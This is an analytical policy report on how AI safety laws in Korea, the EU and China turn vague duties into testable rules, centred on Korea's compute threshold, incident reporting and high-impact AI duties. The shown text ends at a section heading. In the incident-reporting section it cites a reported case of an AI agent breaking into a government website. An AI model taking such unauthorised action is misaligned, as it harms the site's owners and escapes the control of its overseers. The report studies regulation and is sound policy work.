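# How vague legal duties on AI safety become testable technical requirements in Korea, the EU and China

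## What must be added to a vague safety duty before it can be tested?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in South Korea, the European Union and China place safety duties on the companies that develop AI systems or offer them to the public. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is applying it in stages. Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. China has no single AI statute. It governs public chatbots and image generators mainly through "interim measures" that the Cyberspace Administration of China (its internet regulator) and six other government bodies issued in 2023.

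The duties in these laws rest on words like "safety", "risk management" and "acceptable". An engineer cannot tell from these words which test to run or what result would be good enough. Under the AI Act, for instance, providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", but *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that the Act does not fully settle the principles for that judgement. The EU has also not published a method for calculating risk, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). Somebody has to supply the missing content later, in a decree, ministerial notice, guideline, code or technical standard. Who does so, what they know about the technology and whom they consult all affect how much risk the public bears.

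### Why legislatures leave the duty open

A legislature that wants safe roads can forbid driving above 70 miles per hour, or it can require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the first to illustrate a rule and the second to illustrate a principle. Policymakers decide what a rule requires when they draft it, so drivers know in advance what they may do, and a speed camera can check whether they comply. Under a principle, drivers judge for themselves what speed is reasonable, and an official decides afterwards, case by case, whether they chose well. Most real laws fall somewhere in between.

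One argument for open wording in AI law is that a fixed rule fits the products its drafters had in mind, and those products change quickly. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model can still learn the same discrimination from postcodes, and the ban may even stop developers from finding and correcting it. Regulators can also know less than the companies they supervise, so a legislature that writes the details itself may well get them wrong.

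Political compromise also tends to make legal duties vague. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) describes existing laws on data protection and equal treatment as often being compromise texts, which balance the interests of different groups and so don't purely reflect the rights at stake. A word like "acceptable" makes compromise easier, because legislators who disagree about how much risk the public should bear can all vote for it. Whoever applies the word then has to settle that disagreement.

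Schuett and colleagues accept that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce, while specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. For the most advanced models, they still recommend starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. One of their stated assumptions is that regulators are better at assessing a company's practice than at writing detailed rules for it. Anyone who doubts this has reason to want more rules from the start.

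Open wording also weakens accountability. Before a court or legislature allows an interference with a fundamental right, it must normally decide whether the interference is necessary and proportionate to a public purpose. Orwat and colleagues, writing about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, object that open wording leaves this decision to standards bodies and companies, and that a company will weigh the right against its own profit.

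### Risk, residual risk and the criterion

The vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for writers of safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 3 of the AI Act has nearly the same definition. Residual risk is what remains once the safety measures are in place. Tolerable risk, which the guide treats as a synonym of acceptable risk, is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

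On these definitions, a law that requires "safe" AI and a law that requires "acceptable" risk impose the same requirement, and neither can be tested until somebody sets the acceptable level of risk. A risk acceptability criterion sets that level by defining when a residual risk is low enough to go ahead.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives examples of such criteria from other industries, some of them numerical. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Other criteria don't set an absolute number. Safety engineers often have to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and under a principle in European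 transport regulation, a new system must pose no more risk than the existing state of the art.

Developers of the most advanced AI rarely have anything so firm. They mostly use capability thresholds, adding protective measures when a model reaches a certain level of ability. They treat ability as a proxy for risk, usually without a figure for how likely or severe the harm would be. Many developers also use marginal risk, the difference in risk from a baseline, but they choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each developer compares its new model only with what is already on the market, total risk can rise even when each comparison looks acceptable.

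### Six decisions

Suppose a law contains one sentence: "The provider shall keep risks acceptable." Suppose the provider runs a general chatbot that many people ask about their medicines. The law, the chatbot and the figures below are invented.

Somebody must first decide whom the duty covers. It could apply to every provider or only to large ones, with size measured by users, revenue, or the computing power used in training, as in Korea's rule for the biggest models. Counting users or arithmetic operations is technical work, but setting the threshold is a value judgement, because people affected by providers below it get less protection. Orwat and colleagues argue that risk-based regulation in general involves this judgement, since the state tolerates harms below the threshold in return for lower costs and more innovation. Suppose the duty covers chatbots with more than a million users in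 the country.

Deciding which harms count is almost entirely a value judgement. The ISO/IEC guide limits harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Injury from a wrong dose fits that definition, but a chatbot giving worse advice to people who write in a minority language fits it badly. The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, and discrimination violates one of them. Researchers can discover harms and trace their causes, but they have no special authority to decide which harms deserve a law. The example here assumes that the duty covers physical injury from wrong advice about doses.

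Choosing what the test measures is mostly an engineering question, but it also involves value judgments. Nobody can observe the risk of injury directly before release, so the provider needs a proxy, such as the share of a chatbot's answers to a set of medicine questions that pharmacists rate as dangerous. This measures how often the chatbot errs, but not whether users act on the errors or how badly they are hurt. A chatbot can also fail people by refusing to answer, and a measure that counts only dangerous answers rewards refusal. The right balance between kinds of error depends on the field. In medicine it usually matters more to avoid overlooking ill people, and in criminal law to avoid convicting innocent ones.

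Someone must then set the limit, for example at 1 per cent of answers. Technical knowledge can inform this choice, including what rate the best systems can reach, how far pharmacists agree with one another, and what a wrong dose does to the body, but it cannot determine the limit. If users ask 100,000 medicine questions a day, a rate of 1 per cent means 1,000 dangerous answers, and anyone who accepts that rate has judged that the value of the other 99,000 answers justifies the danger. Moral conviction cannot determine the limit either, since a legislature that insists on zero has chosen a limit that no finite test can establish and that perhaps no chatbot can reach.

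Setting a limit therefore always involves both technical questions and value judgements. The ISO/IEC guide includes both in its list of what can determine tolerable risk, which ranges from the values of society to cost effectiveness. Orwat and colleagues go further for fundamental rights. They argue that a limit on a workplace chemical can draw on evidence about the exposure at which harm begins, but that no measurement can show how much discrimination is tolerable.

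Deciding what evidence suffices involves calculating how often a test will give the wrong result. If the provider tests 100 questions and passes with at most one dangerous answer, a chatbot with a true rate of 2 per cent, twice the limit, has a probability of passing of 0.98^100 + 100 × 0.02 × 0.98^99, or about 40 per cent. If the test instead has 1,000 questions and allows at most four dangerous answers, a chatbot exactly at the 1 per cent limit passes less than 3 times in 100. But a chatbot with a true rate of half a per cent, well inside the limit, now fails more than half the time. Somebody still has to decide whether the public or the provider should bear the risk of a wrong result. The pass mark that the test result must meet, 4 in 1,000, is also different from the risk acceptability criterion, which is 1 in 100.

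Finally, someone must judge the result. This could be the provider, an outside laboratory, a regulator or, in the end, a court. Competence to run the test is a technical matter, while independence from the provider and a right of appeal are matters of fairness. People who draft standards face a closely related choice, which ISO/IEC treats as the critical one, about whether the committee assesses the risk of known hazards itself or leaves the assessment to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer does it, a standard can be published and used without containing any limit.

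With all six decisions made, the duty might read: "Before release and after each major update, a provider whose chatbot has more than a million users in the country shall have an accredited laboratory ask it 1,000 unseen questions about medicine doses. The laboratory must find no more than four of the answers dangerous for the chatbot to pass." An engineer can work with this wording, but it is far narrower than the original sentence and doesn't cover fraud, self-harm or discrimination. That is a good reason to keep the broad duty in force beside it.

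### Process, documents and performance

The finished chatbot rule is a performance requirement because it sets a result and leaves the method to the provider. China's pass marks for generative AI are performance requirements too. A process requirement obliges the provider to carry out certain activities, such as keeping a risk plan, looking for hazards, testing, correcting problems and repeating the cycle. A document requirement obliges the provider to write a document, such as a test report or a description of the training data, and keep it or hand it over. Meeting a process or document requirement does not prove that a product is safe, because a provider can plan carefully and still make a dangerous product, or truthfully report that its product is dangerous.

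Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) analysed the process type under that name and contrasted it with rules on technology and rules on performance. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI needs mostly this type. They write that an AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, but a general chatbot has too many uses for a uniform test to cover. They would still add specific rules where a danger is well understood. For example, a chatbot would have to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

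Evidence from other fields also supports planning duties. Toxic air pollution fell in US states with laws on prevention planning, and food-borne illness fell after food producers had to adopt hazard plans. It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. A planning duty in a food plant relies on agreed harms and measurements: an inspector knows what salmonella is and can count it. Such agreement is much of what is missing for chatbots. Orwat and colleagues expect that where standards cover procedure but leave out acceptable levels of risk, companies may concentrate on following the procedure. The provider then decides how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody intended that.

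### The ladder of legal instruments

Any of the six decisions can appear in several kinds of text. The legislature passes an act, the government adds detail by decree, and a ministry adds further detail in a notice. Authorities publish guidelines to explain how to comply. A code sets out practices that companies can sign up to, and expert committees at a standards body write technical standards. The table shows the usual legal force of each kind of text.

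| Kind of text | Korea | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Act of the National Assembly: binding | Regulation of the Parliament and Council: binding | Law of the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee: binding |
| Decree | Presidential enforcement decree: binding | Commission delegated act: binding | State Council regulation: binding |
| Ministry-level rule | Ministerial notice (*gosi*): binding if a statute delegates the matter | Commission implementing act: binding | Departmental rules, including the 2023 interim measures: binding |
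| Guideline | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |
| Code | No special legal role | Code of practice: voluntary | No special legal role |
| Standard | Voluntary unless a law makes it compulsory | Harmonised standard: voluntary, with a legal benefit | GB: mandatory; GB/T: voluntary |

An instrument's rank on this ladder is a poor guide to its practical effect. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains that once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a product that complies with it has a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance in their own way. Codes of practice carry no such presumption. In China, a regulator can give a voluntary standard practical force by assessing services against it before they open to the public.

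The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Korean Legislation System* places Korean notices at the bottom of the national legal hierarchy, and courts have had to decide when they bind anyone outside the government. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that such administrative rules, whatever their name, did not bind outsiders. In 1989 it recognised an exception. When a statute empowers an agency to fill in its content, the agency's rule combines with the statute and binds the public, as long as it stays within the delegation. The Ministry of Government Legislation's manual for drafting administrative rules, *행정규칙 입안심사 기준*, includes both rulings. A rule made under such a delegation may not make the statute's requirements stricter. Even criteria issued without delegation can become binding over time, because an agency that has applied them repeatedly must treat the next applicant equally.

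Korean law also restricts what a notice may contain. A statute may delegate specialised, technical or minor matters to a notice where delegation is unavoidable, but the Ministry of Government Legislation advises that important matters of rights and duties belong in statutes. A limit on risk is hard to place in this division because its engineering details suit a notice, while the judgement about how many people may be harmed looks much more like an important matter of rights.

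## How does Korea turn its safety duty for the largest AI models into reporting rules?

Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act places a safety duty on the companies behind the largest AI models. They must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI's life cycle, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT (information and communication technology). The Act calls these companies "AI business operators", a term that covers both developers and firms that build services on other companies' AI.

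Article 32 leaves much open, including how large a model must be for the duty to apply, what counts as a risk and when the operator has to report. The enforcement decree sets the size threshold. Article 32(3) delegates the methods of compliance to a ministerial notice, so the notice will bind operators once it takes effect.

The ministry published a draft of the notice in September 2025 and invited comments on another draft in August 2026. It does not seem to have issued a final text by mid-November 2026. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a news report from that month, explains the Korean duty from the Act and the decree and does not mention a notice. This is weak evidence that no final text had been issued, since a short news report could have left it out.

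In the meantime, operators have the ministry's safety guidelines, which the ministry released on 22 January 2026. The Act and its decree took effect the same day, according to the US government's market guide *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* summarises the guidelines, which explain how to work out whether the duty applies and who is responsible, how to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks, how to escalate an incident inside the company and report it outside, and how to submit results. They are a reference document, and the ministry may revise them as technology or the law changes.

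### Three conditions at once

The decree applies the duty only to AI that meets all three of its conditions. The AI must have been trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs) in total, use the most advanced AI technology, and pose a risk of wide and serious effects on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

Published accounts disagree on whether an AI must meet all three conditions. The law firm Cooley, writing when the Act took effect, mentions only the compute threshold. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025), by the law firm Baker Botts, says in one place that the September 2025 drafts require both the compute threshold and further criteria, and in another that either is enough. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the fullest account of the August 2026 draft. BSA,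 the Business Software Alliance, is a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. Its paper lists the three conditions as joint requirements, but says a page later that any AI above the compute threshold is covered. The joint reading is better supported, because 김 also reports that an AI must meet every condition.

If compute alone were enough, an engineer could calculate whether the duty covers a model. On the joint reading, someone must also make two judgements without a numerical threshold. One is whether the model is among the "most advanced", which depends on what other models exist, so a model could presumably fall outside the duty as its competitors improve, without becoming any safer. The other is whether its possible effect on basic rights is wide and serious, which is largely a value judgement.

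According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 draft notice contained the additional criteria. By 2026 they were in the decree, so the ministry cannot change them alone.

It is unclear whether any model meets all three conditions today, and 김 names none. Some developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Even a confident estimate above 10^26 would not establish whether a model meets the other two conditions.

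### Counting to 10^26

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model trains on. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A hypothetical model with 1.1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need an estimated 6 × (1.1 × 10^12) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOPs, 1 per cent below the threshold. If a company then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOPs to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller body of text for a particular purpose), the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 FLOPs, which is above the threshold.

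The August draft counts fine-tuning. Its Article 3(2), as BSA quotes it, includes any computation related to training and names data pre-processing as another example. But operators may leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to improving the AI's capabilities, and the draft doesn't define "substantial contribution". The company in the example could argue that slightly more than half of its fine-tuning computation went into failed experiments, leave that portion out, and fall below 10^26 again.

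Including pre-processing can also raise the compute total, which the rule of thumb doesn't account for. Developers often use one model to write training text for another. If a model of the same size wrote a trillion tokens for this purpose, at two operations per parameter per token, it would use 2.2 × 10^24 FLOPs, enough to put the example over the threshold even before fine-tuning. The draft's wording leaves unclear whether writing new text counts as "pre-processing", though it is surely related to training.

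The result also depends on how operators measure computation. Baker Botts lists three methods from the draft guidelines of September 2025: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs. The formula above is a theoretical estimate. A calculation from hardware logs might cover 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed on average. In 143 days they perform about 9.9 × 10^25 operations. If the true average is 41 per cent, the total is above 10^26. An engineer could easily make an error of that size, so two honest operators could disagree about whether the same model exceeds 10^26.

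The method and exclusions an operator chooses may determine whether it has any duty under Article 32 if its model is near the threshold, but they make no difference if the model is far from it.

### Who carries the duty after fine-tuning

If the original developer did the fine-tuning in the example, it is the developer of a model above the threshold, so the duty applies to it if the other two conditions are also met. The case is harder when a different company adapts the finished model.

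Under Article 3(1)2 of the August draft, an operator that brings an AI into scope through a "substantial modification" takes on all the Article 32 duties. The original developer has none of them, because its own model stays below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^25. The modifying company therefore has to assess risks from the whole model, even though it added only about 2 per cent of the compute.

BSA objects that the company modifying a model knows the least about it, because fine-tuning does not give that company access to the original training data, the model's design, the developer's test results or its list of known weaknesses. BSA also complains that the draft never defines "substantial modification", although fine-tuning and continued training are routine. It wants the ministry to define the term and to limit the modifying company's duties to the risks that its own changes create. It also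 says the original developer should not automatically be held responsible for those changes.

The complaint about knowledge is strong, but the one about routine work is weaker, at least for the compute threshold. A modest fine-tuning job on 100 million tokens would add 6.6 × 10^20 FLOPs to the example model, and it would take about 1,500 such jobs in a row on the same model to close a 1 per cent gap to the threshold. The company in the example used roughly 300 billion tokens, which is a major project. But the gap can be much smaller. If one firm's fine-tuning had already brought the model to 9.99 × 10^25 FLOPs, a second firm could cross the threshold with 30 billion tokens and would then take on the duty for everything that the first firm and the developer had done.

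Under BSA's remedy, nobody would have to assess the combined model as a whole, even though its total compute is what brought it into scope. The original developer would have no duties under Article 32 because its model is too small, and the modifying company would be responsible only for its own additions. Requiring the original developer to hand over its test results and known limitations, which BSA doesn't propose, would address the objection more directly.

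A year earlier, another trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), had raised the underlying problem in its comments on the draft decree. It said that Korean law uses "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently, and asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of firms that build AI into their services.

BSA also wants the ministry to confirm that Article 32 covers only models, not systems, because training compute is a property of the model. A model is the underlying technology, and a system combines one or more models with other parts for a particular use. One language model may be part of hundreds of systems, such as translation apps and chatbots. In December 2025 BSA had asked for the opposite in the rules on high-impact AI, where the duty depends on use.

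That position is consistent, but the decree's conditions do not fit it neatly. Compute is a property of the model, while the effect on people's lives and rights depends heavily on what somebody builds with the model and who uses it. An operator that assesses the model alone has to guess at those uses. If the duty covers systems instead, it is unclear whether the developer of a model used in 300 products must do one assessment or 300, or whether the companies that make the products must do them.

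### What operators must report, and when

The August draft defines risk as the likelihood of an infringement of a person's life, body or fundamental rights, together with the severity of the potential harm. The Korean version of BSA's submission follows the draft's wording more closely and includes the phrase "across the AI life cycle". The definition has the same structure as the one in the ISO/IEC guide, but it adds fundamental rights and leaves out property and the environment, although the Korean constitution protects property as a right.

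The draft defines a safety incident as a case where a malfunction of an AI, or a similar cause, makes a risk actually materialise or seriously harms public safety. BSA reads this as a high threshold in principle but worries that it could cover output that is merely inaccurate. The text gives some basis for that worry, because "serious" applies only to harm to public safety. Read literally, the definition covers any infringement of a fundamental right through an AI malfunction, however small, and the rights listed in the constitution range from equality and privacy to the freedom to choose an occupation.

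The definition may also be too narrow to cover misuse. A chatbot that competently helps someone plan an attack has not malfunctioned, and it is unclear whether misuse counts as a "similar cause". The wording would also be hard to apply to real cases. 김 reports that in September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, had broken into a government website. Under the Korean draft, an operator would have to decide whether the agent malfunctioned, and whether the break-in infringed somebody's privacy or seriously harmed public safety. If the break-in did neither, the operator might have nothing to report.

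The draft sets three deadlines for reporting an incident. The operator must first report it within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Within seven days of that first report, the operator must describe its initial response. Within 15 days of the first report, it must file the results in a final report that gives the cause of the incident, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

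This is much faster than the September 2025 draft, which, according to Baker Botts, required a submission within seven days of a serious incident. Under that draft, ordinary results were also due three months after confirmation that the duty applies, one month after a material change or a new risk, and every year after that. BSA's comments on the August draft cover only incidents, so it is unclear from them whether that timetable survives.

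BSA considers the new deadlines too short and compares them with foreign law. The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days where someone may have died, and two days for the most disruptive cases. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. BSA does not mention New York, whose law on the most advanced models takes effect in 2027 and, as 김 reports, requires a report within 72 hours. Korea's first deadline of 24 hours would be strict by comparison, but not unheard of. Unusually, it would apply to every incident, including the minor ones that the loose definition may cover. A narrower definition would make the short deadline much easier to defend.

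It is also unclear when the 24 hours begin. An operator may suspect an incident on Monday, on Wednesday have good reason to believe it happened, and confirm it a week later. BSA wants the clock to start only at confirmation. That would spare the ministry many false alarms, but it would let an operator delay its report by investigating slowly. Starting the clock at reasonable belief would limit both problems.

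BSA proposes replacing the 15-day deadline for the final report with "as soon as practicable". Finding the root cause of a failure in a large model may well take longer than two weeks. But it is odd that BSA asks for precise definitions everywhere else and would replace the one requirement that anyone can check by counting days. A fixed deadline with a right to extend it would also allow for longer investigations. BSA also asks the ministry to accept companies' existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents, such as those based on the international standard ISO/IEC 27035, so that operators don't have to run two processes for the same event.

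BSA calls incident reporting an additional obligation but doesn't press the question of whether a notice can legally impose it. Article 32 requires operators to have a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and to submit results. The ministry can argue that a 24-hour report is simply a way of submitting results. An operator facing a penalty could argue that it is a new duty, which a notice may not add.

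### No limit on the risk itself

The chain from Act to draft notice answers some of the questions that make a duty testable and leaves others to the operator.

| Decision | Answer in the Korean texts | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the duty cover? | Operators of AI that meets the three conditions, and operators whose substantial modification brings an AI into scope | Decree; draft notice |
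| Which harms count? | Infringements of life, body and fundamental rights | Draft notice |
| What does the test measure? | No required measure | Left to the operator |
| How much risk is acceptable? | No limit | Left to the operator |
| What evidence suffices? | Advice on methods, without a required standard of proof | Guidelines |
| Who judges the result? | The operator assesses its own AI and submits the results to the minister | Act |

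None of the published accounts of these texts mentions a limit on risk or a compulsory test. This is fairly good evidence that the draft notice contains neither, because BSA reviewed it for burdens on its members and is unlikely to have missed such a requirement. The evidence is weaker for the guidelines, because Digital Policy Alert's summary of them is brief. The 2025 draft guidelines did include good practice for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Even if the guidelines set a numerical limit on risk, it would not be legally binding.

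The only numerical threshold in the rules is therefore 10^26, which measures the size of the training run. Suppose an operator finds that its model gives useful help with a cyberattack in 5 of 100 attempts. It adds a filter that lowers the figure to 3 and sends the ministry an accurate account. The operator has identified, assessed and mitigated a risk, but the texts give neither it nor the official who reads the account a way to judge whether 3 in 100 is low enough to release the model.

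The draft does mention residual risk in one place, where it requires the follow-up measures in the final incident report to include removing it. Taken literally, this is impossible, because some risk nearly always remains. In practice, the operator will have to stop reducing the risk at some level, and the ministry will have to accept that level or object. Either way, someone will be applying an unwritten criterion for acceptable risk.

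BSA also points out that if every risk that materialises becomes a reportable incident, operators have a reason to assess fewer risks. The ministry could reduce this incentive by making clear that an infringement is reportable whether or not the operator had listed the risk beforehand. The draft's definition already allows that reading.

Judging the submissions will take expertise. The Act provides for an AI safety institute, whose tasks, according to Cooley, include evaluating AI risk and developing standards. Neither Cooley nor BSA describes a role for the institute in accepting or rejecting what operators submit under Article 32, though it is the obvious body to advise the ministry on whether an operator's tests were adequate. *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위* (서, 2026) reports that, at a seminar of the National AI Strategy Committee in October 2026, an executive of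 the Korean firm AIM Intelligence urged the country to build its own capacity to evaluate and control dangerous models.

### Reform before the rules are finished

BSA first asks the ministry to postpone the entire notice. In March 2026 the ministry launched a working group on improving the Act, with members from universities, industry associations and civil society. BSA, which takes part, says the group is expected to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion, whether the duty should apply to models or systems, and who should bear it. If the ministry issued the notice now, it would have to assume answers to all these questions, and companies might prepare for rules that soon change.

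The Ministry of Science and ICT had conceded part of this before BSA wrote. When it launched the group, it acknowledged that some of the opinions it had received on the Act and its decree called for further consultation or amendments. The argument against postponement is that Article 32 is already in force. Without a notice, operators have a binding duty but only non-binding advice on how to fulfil it, and nobody knows how long the amendments will take. Preparing early is also less of a burden than BSA suggests, since the ministry has promised at least a year without fines.

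At the October seminar, Choi Dae-seon, a professor at Soongsil University who heads a research centre on AI safety, argued that the existing categories, including the one based on compute, cannot adequately manage the most advanced AI, whose uses are spreading quickly and unpredictably. His criticism could lead to a broader duty, whereas BSA's doubts about the threshold could lead to a lighter one. For example, a model that needs less than 10^26 FLOPs to become dangerous is outside Article 32 today, but a better criterion might bring it in.

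Some members of the National Assembly would give the state a more direct role. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One of them, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the government designate and manage models that may seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present Act contains only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks an adequate safety regime for high-risk models, which suggests that they consider Article 32 insufficient. Designation would remove the need to calculate whether a model meets the threshold, but it would give officials wide discretion unless the law specified how dangerous a model must be to be designated.

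*AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a team linked to the working group began drafting the group's reform proposals as articles of law. The group is also looking at newer issues such as AI agents. If the amendments replace the compute threshold or shift the duty from one kind of operator to another, the ministry will also have to rewrite the notice, whether or not it has issued it by then.

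## How does Korea define high-impact AI and the duties of those who offer it?

Articles 33 to 35 of Korea's AI Basic Act regulate high-impact AI based on what a system is for, whereas Article 32 depends on the size of a training run. The high-impact rules can therefore cover a small program that ranks job applicants and leave out a far larger chatbot. They leave two value judgements open: how serious a system's effect on people must be for it to count as high-impact, and how much risk its operator may leave in place. The minister can decide the first when an operator asks, but operators largely decide the second themselves.

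### Ten fields and a serious effect

The Act lists ten fields:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- healthcare
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- judgements that seriously affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
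- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary education

An eleventh entry lets the government add fields by presidential decree, according to the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The law firm ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes a two-part test for high-impact AI, in which a system must be used in a listed field and be capable of significantly affecting life, safety or basic rights. The Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline for operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (2026), gives this full definition in one row of its glossary but in another defines the term simply as AI systems in high-impact fields. Under the shorter definition, a program that orders bandages for a hospital might qualify. The two-part test is better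 supported, because the draft decree tells the minister to weigh the effect, seriousness and frequency of the risk as well as the field.

None of those three factors has a threshold, but operators can consult the ministry's determination guideline. According to Baker Botts, the version in the September 2025 draft package had separate criteria for each field, with worked cases. The law firm BKL advises companies to check all their uses of AI against the criteria. The cases help most when a product resembles one of them, which a new kind of product may not. The ministry can also revise the cases quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026) records that the ministry published the guideline on 22 January 2026 and adopted a new version a week later. Officials can therefore change what counts as high-impact AI in practice without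 a new decree, though the guideline does not bind courts.

### Asking the minister

Article 33 requires every operator to check in advance whether its AI is high-impact. An operator that is unsure may ask the minister to confirm. The ministry's impact assessment guideline, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), reproduces the procedure from the draft decree. The operator sends outlines of the product and the training data, along with material showing how people use the system and what results it gives. The minister has 30 days to reply and can extend this once, by up to 30 days.

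The minister may consult an expert committee at this stage. An operator that disagrees with the answer has 10 days to request a second review. The minister must then consult the committee and reply within another 30 days. A contested case can therefore take about 100 days. The committee only advises, so the minister still makes the value judgement.

In October 2025, the trade association CCIA listed this way of deciding which systems are high-impact among its serious concerns about the draft decree. The procedure also leaves out people affected by a system, such as a rejected job applicant or a patient, because Article 33 gives operators the right to ask for confirmation but doesn't give it to them. An operator that wrongly concludes its system is not high-impact has no reason to ask, and the article doesn't require it to disclose that conclusion, so the procedure mainly catches the mistakes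 of careful companies.

### Five duties and a notice that can only recommend

Once a system counts as high-impact, Article 34 requires the operator to take five kinds of measures, and a sixth item allows the national AI committee to add more. The ministry's notice gives more detail but leaves much for the operator to decide.

| Duty in the Act | What the notice adds | What the operator decides |
|---|---|---|
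| Risk management | A policy and a responsible organisation, covering the whole life cycle | How to score risks and how much may remain |
| Explanation, as far as technically possible | Grounds for the system's results and an outline of its training data | What users need to have explained |
| User protection | Lawful data, defences against attack, testing, monitoring and a plan for compensation | How much testing is enough |
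| Human oversight | Criteria for intervening, a way to stop or change the system at once, regular checks and training | When a person steps in |
| Documents | An up-to-date record of the other four | Whether to combine them in one file |

Under Article 34, the minister may set these details by notice and "recommend" that operators comply, so this notice is not binding, unlike the one under Article 32. This is easy to miss because the notice's articles use "must" throughout. An operator that ignores the notice still needs some kind of risk management plan, because the Act itself requires one.

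The binding duties that the decree adds concern disclosure and record-keeping. Operators must post the main points of their plans, excluding trade secrets, on a website or at their premises, along with the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system. They must keep written evidence of their measures for five years. A company that uses another operator's system is credited with the risk management, explanation and user protection measures that operator has taken, unless the company significantly changes the system's function. Under the operator guideline, a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system counts as having made such a change and takes on a developer's duties.

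The Act also narrows the protection by defining "user" as whoever receives the AI product or service. In the impact assessment guideline's example of software that marks pupils' foreign-language essays, the user is the school or the teacher, and the pupil falls into a separate category, "affected person". Where harm would fall mainly on people other than users, as at a nuclear plant, the operator guideline says that protecting them goes beyond the legal meaning of the duty, but asks operators to consider them anyway.

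### An allowable level that the operator sets

The operator guideline defines risk management as identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, then treating them until they reach an "allowable" level. Its chapter on risk management covers these steps in order.

To analyze and evaluate risks, the operator must set suitable criteria for how severe each risk is and how often it might occur. It must also identify the groups that could gain or lose from the system and check for an imbalance between them. This is useful because a single average can hide that one group gets the benefits while another bears the risk.

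To treat a risk, the operator can eliminate it, mitigate it, monitor it (which includes sharing it through contracts or insurance) or accept it. Acceptance is for "minor" risks, and the guideline's example is launching a product despite a risk. The operator must then check whether its measures worked and, if any risk remains, try to reduce it to an allowable level. The self-check list includes a box to tick for whether the residual risk is allowable.

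The guideline doesn't specify what level of risk is allowable, or who besides the operator should decide. In its template, the operator rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and adds the two ratings. A total of 9 or 10 is a critical risk, 8 is high, 7 is simply "risk", 5 or 6 is low and anything less is very low. But the operator defines what a 5 means, and the template doesn't specify which totals rule out a launch. The scale ranks an operator's risks against each other, which can help the operator decide what to fix first, but it lacks a risk acceptability criterion, which would have to specify when to stop fixing them.

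Adding the ratings also gives odd results. Of the 25 possible pairs, 15 come out as low or very low, including the highest severity with the lowest likelihood, which is how a rare catastrophe would be rated.

### What the ministry borrowed

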